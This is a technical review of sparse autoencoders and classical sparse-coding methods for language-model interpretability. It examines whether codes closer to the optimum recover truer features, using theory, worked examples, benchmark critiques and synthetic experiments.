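# Whether closer-to-optimal sparse codes yield more interpretable or more useful features

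## Sparse codes, optimality and the ways features are scored

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,304 numbers. Most of them respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time rarely shows what the activation represents. The field's working hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) suggest in *Sparse but Wrong* that the activation at the token "Canada" might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

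A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. It can do so if the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. The interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at once. But with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many weighted sums give the same activation vector, so the vector alone doesn't determine which sum the network used. Interpretability researchers therefore assume sparsity and look for a sum with few terms that comes close to the vector.

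A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on millions of another network's activations. It learns a set of directions, called the dictionary, and a quick way to find the few that make up each activation. Each direction is an atom, and the weights on the atoms for one activation form a sparse code. The quick method is only approximate, and slower methods from signal processing find better codes. This raises the question of whether those codes also give features that are easier to understand or work better in practice. The question became more pressing in 2025, when several groups reported that simpler methods beat SAEs on practical tasks.

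### The objective and the encoder

Write x for an activation, D for the dictionary with atoms d₁ to dₘ as its columns, and h for a sparse code. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, state the problem in its exact form:

minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D hᵢ‖² over D and all hᵢ, subject to ‖dⱼ‖ = 1 and ‖hᵢ‖₀ ≤ k

The sum is the squared reconstruction error over all activations. The number of non-zero weights in a code is written ‖h‖₀ and usually called L0. It is limited to k, so each activation can use at most k atoms. Every atom has length one, which fixes the scale of the weights.

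Even with the dictionary fixed, finding the best code is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case efficiently, because in the worst case it has to search through combinations of atoms. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms contains about 134 million pairs, and practical codes use tens of atoms at a time. A common alternative is to replace the count of nonzero weights with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values, the L1 norm, and minimise ½‖x − D h‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem is convex for a fixed dictionary, so a solver can reach the true minimum. However, this minimum solves a slightly different problem from the original, and the penalty shrinks all the weights that remain nonzero.

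An SAE avoids solving anything at the moment of use. It computes the code and the reconstruction x̂ as

h = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the atoms of the dictionary, the b terms are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. ReLU zeroes negative values, JumpReLU zeroes values below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. BatchTopK applies the same cut across a batch of activations, so each activation keeps k values on average. Each coordinate of h is called a latent and corresponds to one atom. Researchers inspect latents and label them as features. The encoder and decoder are trained together by gradient descent to reduce the reconstruction error, with a sparsity penalty where σ does not enforce sparsity by itself.

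Using one encoder for all activations is called amortised inference, whereas per-sample inference solves a new optimisation problem for each activation. The reason to amortise is speed, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that amortising is most attractive when the data set is large and the dictionary is many times wider than the activation. The drawback is the amortisation gap, the difference between the loss of the encoder's code and the loss of the best code for the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap vanishes only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the usual one-layer encoder cannot do this for all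 sparse inputs.

### Classical algorithms

Matching pursuit (MP) builds a code one atom at a time. It starts with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained. At each step it takes the inner product of the residual with every atom (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add), which measures how far the residual points along that atom. It selects the atom with the largest value, uses that value as the weight, and subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual. It repeats this for k steps. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) selects atoms in the same greedy way but refits all the weights after each step, so that the selected atoms together explain as much of the activation as possible. Neither method drops an atom after selecting it.

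FISTA solves the version with the L1 penalty. It starts from a code of zeros and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the reconstruction error, then shrinks every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, setting the smallest ones to exactly zero. The older ISTA algorithm follows the same procedure, but FISTA adds momentum from earlier steps, which makes it converge faster.

These three methods take the dictionary as given. To learn one, classical methods alternate between coding the data and improving the atoms. DL-FISTA uses FISTA for the coding step. K-SVD codes all activations with a pursuit method, then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the activations that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and replaces the atom with the direction that best fits what remains, adjusting the weights as well. K-SVD was too slow for language models until Valentin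 and colleagues cut the running time from weeks to minutes with batching and precomputed inner products, and ran it on millions of activations.

Some methods are hybrids. An MP-SAE trains its dictionary by gradient descent, like other SAEs, but computes its codes by matching pursuit instead of with an encoder matrix. Inference-time optimisation keeps a trained SAE's dictionary but replaces its encoder with a solver.

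### An example with three atoms

An example with three atoms in a plane shows how these methods differ and why a good fit can prove little. Let d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. Suppose the true features behind an input x are d1 with weight 1.0 and d2 with weight 0.9, so x = (1, 0.9), and each code may use two atoms. The inner products of x with the atoms are 1.0 for d1, 0.9 for d2 and 1.32 for d3. Because d3 lies between d1 and d2, it scores highest even though it played no part in making x.

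| Method | Code | Squared error | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest inner products as weights | 1.32·d3 + 1.0·d1 | 0.65 | 2.32 |
| MP | 1.32·d3 + 0.208·d1 | 0.024 | 1.53 |
| OMP | 1.125·d3 + 0.325·d1 | 0 | 1.45 |
| True code | 1.0·d1 + 0.9·d2 | 0 | 1.9 |

The top row shows the code a TopK SAE would give if its encoder rows equalled its atoms. This code counts the overlap between d3 and d1 twice, so it overshoots. A trained encoder has its own weights and can reduce this error, but only to a limited extent because it has just one matrix and one threshold. MP avoids the double counting because it subtracts 1.32·d3 first, which leaves only 0.208 along d1. OMP refits both weights and reconstructs the input perfectly.

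OMP has reached the optimum of the stated objective with the wrong pair of atoms. The reconstruction error is zero for both this code and the true one, so it cannot distinguish them. An L1 penalty would favor the wrong code, whose weights sum to 1.45 rather than 1.9, so FISTA with a small λ would also select d3 and d1, with both weights slightly shrunk. The approximation improves down the table from the crude rule to OMP, but the choice of atoms stays equally wrong.

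The example deliberately uses few dimensions and atoms that overlap heavily. Valentin and colleagues cite a classical condition that guarantees OMP and L1 methods will recover a code if k, the number of atoms in it, is smaller than ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest overlap between two atoms. Here μ is 0.8, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single atom. Recovery is more likely in a space with many dimensions and little overlap, but whether a language model offers such a space is an empirical question.

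### Three ways to fall short

A learned feature can miss the true one for three separate reasons, and a better solver affects each of them differently.

The code may be poor for the given dictionary, as in the top row of the table. This is the amortisation gap in the strict sense, and a better solver closes it by definition. An easy test is to keep the dictionary, replace the encoder with a solver and compare the results.

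The dictionary itself may be poor, and if it lacks a feature's direction, no choice of weights can recover that feature. A better solver helps here only indirectly, through training, because each update of the atoms depends on the current codes. To tell a bad dictionary from bad codes, O'Neill and colleagues used synthetic data and varied what their methods were given. In one experiment, the encoder trained directly on the true codes. In another, the methods received the true dictionary and only had to infer the codes. In the last, they had to find both. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran FISTA on both the dictionary an SAE had learned and the true one, so any difference between the runs comes from the dictionary. The optimality gap is the difference between the objective value that the dictionary and codes together achieve and the best attainable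 value.

Finally, the objective may have its optimum somewhere other than at the true features. A perfect solver then returns the wrong features, and closing the optimality gap can move an SAE's features away from the true ones. The three-atom example is a mild case, in which the true code ties with a false one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a stronger example in *Sparse but Wrong*. Their toy model had 50 perpendicular true features, with correlations between them and 11 active on average, but they allowed the SAE only five active latents. The trained SAE reached a mean squared error of 2.73 with atoms that mixed correlated features, whereas an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. In a smaller model with five features, they started training at the true solution with an L0 of 1.8, where 2 was correct, and training moved the atoms away from that solution.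 This happens because, if two features tend to occur together and the SAE can use only one latent for them, a blend of both directions reconstructs more than either direction alone.

That result depends on the sparsity limit. The same SAEs recovered the features exactly when the L0 was set to the true value. But nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, and the two authors argue that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

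Hierarchies among concepts cause the same kind of problem. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) gives the example of "pig" and "mammal". In a faithful code, a pig activates both latents. If the "mammal" latent instead represents "mammal except pig", a pig activates only one, so the code is sparser but plainly a worse description. Researchers call this feature absorption. The paper also describes the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per activation, which could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining any of it.

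### Scores where the true features are known

Reconstruction error measures the fit, and a separate score has to measure the features. The two can be far apart. On one synthetic benchmark, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 100 explained 89% of the variance in the data, while the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest learned atom was only 0.49. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

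The usual score for recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). An algorithm pairs learned features one to one with true ones to maximize total agreement, and the MCC is the average agreement over the pairs. O'Neill and colleagues measure agreement with the Pearson correlation, which they apply to the codes to test inference and to the atoms to test the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use the absolute cosine similarity between atoms and true directions, which tests only the dictionary. In the three-atom example, this second MCC is 1.0 for every row of the table because all the methods have the true dictionary, regardless of how they use it. *SynthSAEBench* therefore adds an F1 score, which treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching true feature. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall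 (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

All of these scores need the true features, and so they exist only for synthetic data. For a language model researchers depend on proxies.

### Auto-interpretability scores

Auto-interpretability tests whether a short description predicts when a latent is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which an explainer model reads 40 snippets of text where the latent is active. Each snippet is 32 tokens long and has the relevant tokens marked. The explainer writes an explanation, and a second model uses it to make predictions about new text. Variants of the pipeline differ in what the second model predicts.

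- In simulation scoring it estimates the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- In detection scoring it says, for each whole passage, whether the latent is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing it sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marks are in the right places.

Simulation is the oldest of these methods and takes the most compute. Fuzzing scores correlate best with simulation scores. Detection depends less on the exact token than fuzzing does and more on context, so an explanation that names the right word but misses the circumstances in which the latent responds to it can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues also define a score for effects on output, which tests whether the explanation fits the text the model writes when someone directly changes the latent.

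The scores depend on how the test set is built. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection on 1,000 latents, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For each latent, the judge is given 14 passages, ten chosen at random and four because the latent is active there. If the latent is inactive on the random passages, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.84 is less impressive than it first looks. O'Neill and colleagues instead compute an F1 score from at least five active and five inactive examples, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from *SAEBench*.

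A high score means that someone can describe the latent's activity in words. It does not show that the network uses the latent or that anybody wanted the concept. The procedure needs readable text, so it cannot run on synthetic vectors, but it does not require the network to have learned anything.

### Probing and intervention

Sparse probing starts from a concept chosen in advance, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. A simple classifier, usually logistic regression, learns to detect the concept from the SAE's latents. The SAE has isolated the concept if one latent is enough, rather than spreading it over several. Training the classifier on all the latents tests whether the information survived the encoding, and the fair comparison is a raw-activation probe, which is the same classifier trained on the original activations. *SAEBench* averages activations over a passage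 and gives the classifier the latents whose mean activity differs most between positive and negative examples. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five data sets. A later addition to the suite, sae-probes, covers 113 data sets and tunes the classifier by cross-validation.

Intervention tests change latents and measure the effects. RAVEL, the most direct, copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the language model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier that conflates two concepts, such as profession and gender, switches off the latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse. The unlearning test forces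 latents linked to hazardous biology to negative values and checks that the model then fails questions on that subject but still answers others.

These metrics, together with auto-interpretability, ordinary sparse probing and a measure of absorption, are seven of the eight in *SAEBench*, the standard suite, which Karvonen and colleagues released with more than 200 SAEs. The eighth, loss recovered, measures how well the language model predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its activations. It equals 1 if the model predicts as well as before and 0 if it does no better than with activations set to zero. Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient.

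| Score | What it requires | Synthetic vectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Activations | Yes |
| MCC, F1 of latents | True features | Yes, and nowhere else |
| Auto-interpretability | Text, and a language model as judge | No |
| Sparse probing, SCR, TPP | Activations with concept labels | Yes, with true features as the labels |
| Absorption | Activations for single words, labelled by first letter | Not in its standard form |
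| RAVEL, unlearning, loss recovered | A language model that runs on altered activations | No |

Sparse probing, SCR and TPP work on both kinds of data, so they can be checked against the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) did this with 35 synthetic SAEs of five architectures. Sparse probing held up fairly well, with a rank correlation with the MCC of about 0.5 to 0.9 for most tasks on features the SAEs could learn. However, it saturated when the classifier could use 16 latents, with accuracies above 0.99 for almost every SAE even though the MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its usual setting had no correlation with the MCC. SCR ranked an SAE made of the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and its correlation with the MCC was −0.64 when it switched off 500 latents. A gain or loss on SCR or TPP is therefore weak evidence about the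 quality of an SAE's features.

Noise also affects the other scores. Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds and found that two single runs had to differ by more than 0.016 on auto-interpretability, 0.035 on sparse probing with one latent, or 0.004 on sae-probes with one latent for the difference to be meaningful. These thresholds cover only scoring noise, and retraining the SAE adds more. In a comparison of four variants of a single architecture, each trained three times, only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would produce. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were two settings of sae-probes and one part of RAVEL.

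## What theory says about optimal codes and true features

Replacing an SAE's encoder with a better solver can bring its codes closer to the true ones only if the encoder's codes are clearly worse than the best available and the code with the lowest loss is the true one. There are theorems on both conditions, but their assumptions may not hold for language models. Here n is the number of dimensions of the activation, m is the number of true features, and k is the largest number of features active at once.

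### The amortisation-gap theorem

O'Neill and colleagues prove that an SAE's one-layer encoder cannot recover every sparse code in an idealised case where another solver could. In this case, at most k of the m features are active at once, with k at least 2. The activation has fewer than m dimensions but at least k log(m/k), and the true dictionary D satisfies the restricted isometry property, which keeps different sparse codes from producing the same activation. Under these assumptions, compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees recovery up to sign.

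The proof begins with activations that contain a single feature. Let E be the encoder matrix. A code h produces the activation Dh, which the encoder maps to the pre-activations EDh before applying the nonlinearity. The m × m matrix ED has rank at most n because the activations are n-dimensional. The pre-activations therefore span at most n dimensions, while the m one-feature codes span m, so no purely linear encoder can recover them all.

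The rank argument alone doesn't rule out recovering the features, because ReLU can remove unwanted negative values. For example, three unit atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise inner products of −0.5. If the encoder's rows equal these atoms and only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the pre-activations are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU returns the correct code of 1, 0, 0. This encoder recovers three features from two dimensions, as long as they occur one at a time.

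The encoder fails when two features occur together. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the pre-activations are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder returns 0.5, 0.5, 0 instead of 1, 1, 0. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this code but make the one-feature codes wrong. The activation still determines the correct code, because only one non-negative code with at most two of these atoms produces it.

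The general proof uses the same addition. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the pre-activation for feature 1 is its correct value plus a contribution from feature 2, so that contribution must be zero. The same applies to every pair of features, so every off-diagonal entry of ED would have to be zero. ED would then have rank m, but its rank cannot exceed n.

O'Neill and colleagues prove this for ReLU without a bias, but the addition step also works with a bias and with JumpReLU or TopK. A bias adds the same constant whichever features are present, so it can't cancel interference that depends on which ones are present. The step requires only that the activation function either set a value to zero or pass it on unchanged, and JumpReLU and TopK both do this, as ReLU does.

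However, the theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, so it holds even if the encoder gets only one code slightly wrong. It gives no estimate of the gap on real data. It also doesn't distinguish an encoder that selects the wrong latents from one that selects the right latents but gives them the wrong weights, as in the example with three atoms at 120 degrees. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with older results in which a one-layer encoder, starting close to the true dictionary, finds the active features with high probability when the codes are random. The argument doesn't apply to encoders that have several layers or refine their estimates repeatedly.

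### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a more quantitative limit and separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of their directions. They are linearly accessible if, for each feature, the inner product of the activation with some fixed vector gives the feature's strength to within a small error. Features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

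Interference is again the obstacle. The readout for feature i returns its strength plus a small contribution from every other active feature, proportional to the overlap between that feature's direction and the readout vector. With k features active, these contributions all have the same sign in the worst case, so each must be smaller than the permitted error divided by k. The typical overlap between random directions is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so making it k times smaller takes about k² times as many dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement does much better, even when the readout vectors differ from the feature directions. They extend this lower bound on dimensions to readouts, such as SAE latents, that have a bias and an activation function and only have to decide whether a feature is present.

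*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) analyzes a typical case instead of the worst case, with the set of k active features fixed in advance and the feature directions random. The active features' contributions then have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of k, and the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k.

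| Readout | What it guarantees | Dimensions needed, up to constants | For m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear solver | Every k-sparse code | k log(m/k) | about 920 |
| Linear | Every k-sparse code, with a small error | at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) | about 20,000 |
| Linear | A fixed set of active features, with high probability | k log m | about 1,400 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the first two figures and note that a typical model width of 4,096 lies between them. They conclude that a solver could recover concepts that a linear probe cannot. But all three figures in the last column are calculated with the unknown constants set to 1, so they show how the requirements grow and can't be used to predict whether a given model meets them.

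Vompa's bound has explicit constants. Without noise, it is enough for n to be at least (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ), where ε is the permitted error and δ is the probability that any feature exceeds it. Separating an active feature of strength 1 from an inactive one requires ε to be at most about 0.5. With δ at 1%, the bound requires about 15,300 dimensions to read 100 active features out of a million, and 4,096 dimensions are enough for only 26. The linear growth is less reassuring than the table suggests. A single linear readout should work well for codes with about 20 active features in a model of ordinary width, but the bound does not guarantee this for 100.

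Both analyses are simplified. A trained network can arrange its features better than at random, for example by reducing interference between features that often occur together. It can also arrange them worse, or learn to give related concepts similar directions. Vompa calls the connection to how language models work speculative.

### When the best code is the true code

For a known dictionary, the simplest guarantee is the coherence condition k < ½(1 + 1/μ), which covered only one-atom codes in the earlier example with atoms in a plane. The condition is also restrictive in high dimensions, where covering codes with 50 atoms still requires the largest overlap μ to be below 1/99, about 0.01. By the Welch bound, a classical limit on how far apart a set of directions can be, μ is at least 0.019 for any 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. Even if a dictionary of this size were ideally spaced, the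 guarantee would cover only codes with up to 26 atoms, and atoms for related concepts presumably overlap far more.

The restricted isometry property is less strict because it looks at groups of atoms instead of the single worst pair. A dictionary has the property at order 2k if

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every code h with at most 2k non-zero weights and some δ below 1. The order is 2k because the difference between two k-sparse codes can have 2k non-zero weights. If two such codes gave the same activation, D would map their difference to zero, which the left-hand inequality forbids. When δ is below about 0.41, minimising the L1 norm recovers the code, and noise in the activation causes only a limited error. Random dictionaries have the property with high probability once n reaches the order of k log(m/k). For a particular trained dictionary nobody can check it directly, because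 there are far too many groups of 2k atoms.

These results assume that the dictionary is known. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish this case from the harder problem of identifying the dictionary, which also requires the data to meet certain conditions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a strong uniqueness result for the dictionary. Suppose a well-behaved dictionary of m atoms describes every activation exactly, using at most k atoms for each. Then no other well-behaved dictionary can do so with fewer atoms per activation, and any dictionary with fewer than m atoms needs at least 2k atoms for some activation. A dictionary with the same m and k must be the same dictionary.

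This holds only if every combination of k features occurs in the data, with enough variety in the features' strengths. With 16,384 features and k = 50 there are about 10^146 combinations, so no data set comes close to containing them all. For dictionary learning, the variety of the samples therefore matters more than their number, since another billion tokens with the same co-occurrence patterns would not help separate features that always appear together.

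A second theorem by Peng and colleagues applies more directly to SAEs because it covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately optimal. Such a dictionary recovers the most common features in the data if its loss is within a constant factor of the best attainable, and larger dictionaries recover more of them. The theorem also assumes that the sparsity is set appropriately and that each feature in a pair sometimes occurs without the other. Under these conditions, an SAE can find the common features without reaching the optimum, and getting closer to it would matter mainly for rarer features.

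The theory predicts that features found by small SAEs will persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different data sets shared between 26% and 59% of their features. This is good evidence that SAEs converge on something in the data, but agreement can't show that the model uses the shared features, and two SAEs with the same objective could also make the same mistake.

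### How an optimal code can be wrong

Feature absorption, as in the earlier case of "pig" and "mammal", is such a mistake, and simple arithmetic shows why the objective rewards it. Suppose feature C occurs only with feature P. Let both features have strength 1, and let their directions, c and p, be perpendicular unit vectors. An activation with P alone is then p, and an activation with both is p + c. The true dictionary contains p and c. Another dictionary of the same size contains p and a unit vector q that points along p + c.

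| Activation with both P and C | Honest atoms p and c | Atoms p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1·p + 1·c | 1.41·q |
| Non-zero weights | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error with only one atom allowed | 1 | 0 |
| P latent active? | Yes | No |

The two dictionaries give the same code for P alone. For P with C, the rival's code is sparser by either measure and reconstructs the input no worse, so every common version of the objective scores the rival at least as well. But the rival's P latent now means "P without C". If one in five tokens with P also has C, the latent fails to fire on 20% of the tokens it should detect. The objective causes this error, and an ideal optimiser would find the merged atom more reliably than a poor one.

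The dictionary with the merged atom q saves a whole atom only when C has a fixed strength relative to P. If P has strength a and C has a smaller strength b that varies independently, this dictionary also needs two atoms, with the code (a − b)·p + 1.41b·q. Its weights sum to a + 0.41b, compared with a + b for the code that uses the true features. An L1 penalty therefore still favours the merged atom, although the P latent becomes weaker instead of inactive.

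A strict hierarchy isn't necessary either. If C sometimes occurs alone, the honest dictionary needs one atom for it and the rival needs two (1.41·q − 1·p). The rival is still sparser on average if P is present in more than half of the cases where C occurs. However, the rival's code for C alone has a negative weight, which a standard ReLU SAE can't produce, so such an SAE would either reconstruct C alone with some error or need another latent for it.

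The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't exclude any of this, because a hierarchy violates its requirement that features occur in all combinations. The theorem also limits the largest number of atoms in any code, whereas L1 penalties and BatchTopK act on the average, which merged atoms reduce the most. Their recovery result, with an adjustment, extends to hierarchies and predicts that a large enough SAE with suitable sparsity will represent both parent and child. In their tests on word prefixes, geography and biological species, recovery at every level was highest in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents, and some parent features disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. This suggests that greater width can relieve the problem, at least in embedding models, but not that a better solver at the same width would.

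The objective also ignores context, because it scores each token separately. Under a standard probabilistic reading, minimising it means finding the most probable codes, assuming that the codes of different tokens are independent. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* includes a proof that shuffling the activations along with their codes leaves the loss unchanged. But neighbouring words, like neighbouring patches of an image, usually share a subject, and this context could help to choose between codes that fit one activation equally well. The same paper introduces an SAE for vision models that encourages neighbouring patches to share part of their codes. On activations from the image model DINOv2, its features matched labelled concepts better, but its reconstruction was worse. Moving away from the optimum of the usual objective therefore improved the features for images,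 but this result doesn't show whether the same would work for text.

### Bad minima and unstable codes

Training may also fail to reach the optimum. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example with two perpendicular features and two latents. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as the midpoint between them, while the second never responds. The loss is 1 when it could be 0, but the gradient is zero, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss as long as the same latents respond to the same features. Tang and colleagues prove that such a trap exists for every way of dividing the features among latents that gives some latent more than one feature, provided an encoder can produce that division. These features are bad because the optimisation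 failed, so better optimisation should help in such cases. In an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting latents that had stopped responding did lower the final loss.

Tang and colleagues also show that an SAE can reach almost zero loss without recovering any true feature. If there are more latents than features, the equations for perfect reconstruction have many solutions, and only some of them match the features. This result is limited because the analysis assumes that each feature is active on at most one in m inputs, and the simplified loss counts only inputs with a single active feature. The loss therefore leaves out the varied combinations of features that make the dictionary unique in the theorem of Peng and colleagues. Real activations fall between these extremes, since many features are active at once but far from every combination occurs.

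When the true features are unknown, researchers can check whether two training runs agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents, so runs that agree on the dictionary can still disagree on the codes. They also show that both dictionary and codes are nearly unique if reconstruction error is low and the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations of atoms that occur in the data, a requirement that is much easier to check than the full property. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and enough variety in which atoms occur together.

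Nelson and colleagues then trained several SAEs with different random seeds on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents. AbsTopK allows negative weights, iSAE adds a penalty on overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together, and iSAE-ME adds an encoder that refines its code in five steps, much as ISTA does. To compute code overlap, they matched the atoms between two runs, then divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either.

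| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap, own encoder | Code overlap, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least reproducible dictionary and codes. On synthetic data, the same change had made the codes almost perfectly reproducible, so the theory worked where its assumptions held. Nelson and colleagues attribute the different result on real activations to difficulties in optimisation. The last column also counts against the idea that better inference reveals truer features. Keeping each dictionary but replacing its encoder with OMP reduced the agreement between two runs on which latents were active, in all four cases. The DINOv2 results showed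 both patterns too.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) may have produced less consistent codes than the encoders because the learned dictionaries contain many atoms that fit an input almost equally well. Small differences between two dictionaries could then change which atoms OMP picks. A simple encoder could be more consistent just because it is less sensitive to these differences, and its codes could still be wrong. But if OMP were recovering one true code from both dictionaries, its codes should have agreed more than the encoders' did.

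### Whether a network could use features that need a solver

Some researchers doubt that per-sample inference is the right goal. A neural network layer takes inner products with its input and then applies a nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues quote an early statement of this point from Elhage and colleagues (2022), who argued that a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in a single step. A layer can't run an iterative algorithm such as FISTA or matching pursuit. If a feature shows up only after many rounds of subtracting and refitting, the next layer can't respond to it reliably, and an explanation based on that feature may describe something the network never uses. On this view, the SAE encoder's weakness is an advantage because the encoder can detect roughly what a layer can detect.

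A language model, however, has many layers. Each one adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, which later layers read. Several layers together could therefore estimate the features, correct for interference and estimate them again. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers, the architecture behind language models, can implement a learned version of ISTA, and concludes that transformers could pack features more densely than an SAE encoder can read.

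The first argument is sound for a single reading step, but it supports less than its proponents need. In the example with three atoms at 120 degrees, suppose earlier layers added features 1 and 2 to the activation, each at strength 1. A neuron that reads along the first atom receives 0.5, which is also the value the SAE encoder gives for feature 1. A solver gives 1, which matches what the earlier layers wrote. The interference in the neuron's reading doesn't mean the written features aren't real. The SAE encoder's form also doesn't guarantee that its values match what later layers read, since its weights are trained for reconstruction and don't come from those layers. The encoder also has to estimate every feature at once, whereas a neuron needs only the few that matter for its output.

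The reply establishes only that a transformer can implement an iterative algorithm, not that training on text produces one. Such an algorithm would take up layers and neurons that the model could use for other things. When few features are active, a linear readout is accurate enough, so there is no need to assume the model uses one. An iterative algorithm becomes a serious possibility if a hundred or more features are active in a few thousand dimensions, but the true number is unknown.

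Neither argument justifies trusting one kind of code in advance. If only a solver detects a latent, we need separate evidence that the network uses it. Low reconstruction error can't provide that evidence, because the network receives only the weighted sum, not the code. The more direct test is to change a single latent and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

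## Tests on synthetic data where the true features are known

Researchers who generate activations themselves know which features each one contains, so they can check whether codes closer to optimal also identify those features more accurately. The results depend heavily on how the activations are generated. Solvers recover the features better than SAEs do when the features are independent and the dictionary has an atom for each. But when the features are correlated and outnumber the atoms, the method with the best reconstruction has had some of the worst features.

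### Independent features

O'Neill and colleagues generated activations from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time, and compared four methods: an SAE with the usual one-layer encoder, an SAE with a hidden layer added to the encoder (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), sparse coding, and inference-time optimisation. Sparse coding had no encoder and adjusted both the codes and the dictionary by gradient descent on the L1 objective. The table shows the MCC of each method's codes.

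| What the method receives | SAE | MLP encoder | SAE with inference-time optimisation | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True codes, as training targets | Baseline | About 0.1 higher | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| True dictionary | Baseline | Nearly 10% higher | Highest | Same as inference-time optimisation |
| Neither | Baseline | About the same | About the same | More than 10% higher |

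The better methods reached an MCC of roughly 0.6 when given the true codes, 0.75 when given the true dictionary, and 0.7 to 0.8 when given neither. The training objectives differed across these settings, so only comparisons between methods within the same setting mean much.

Inference-time optimisation gave the best codes when it had the true dictionary, but with the SAE's dictionary it hardly improved on the SAE's own encoder. The solver was the same in both cases, so the SAE's dictionary must have limited the codes. Sparse coding did better because it also learned a better dictionary, with an MCC about 10% above the SAE's. The MLP's dictionary was better than the SAE's by a similar margin, although its codes were not.

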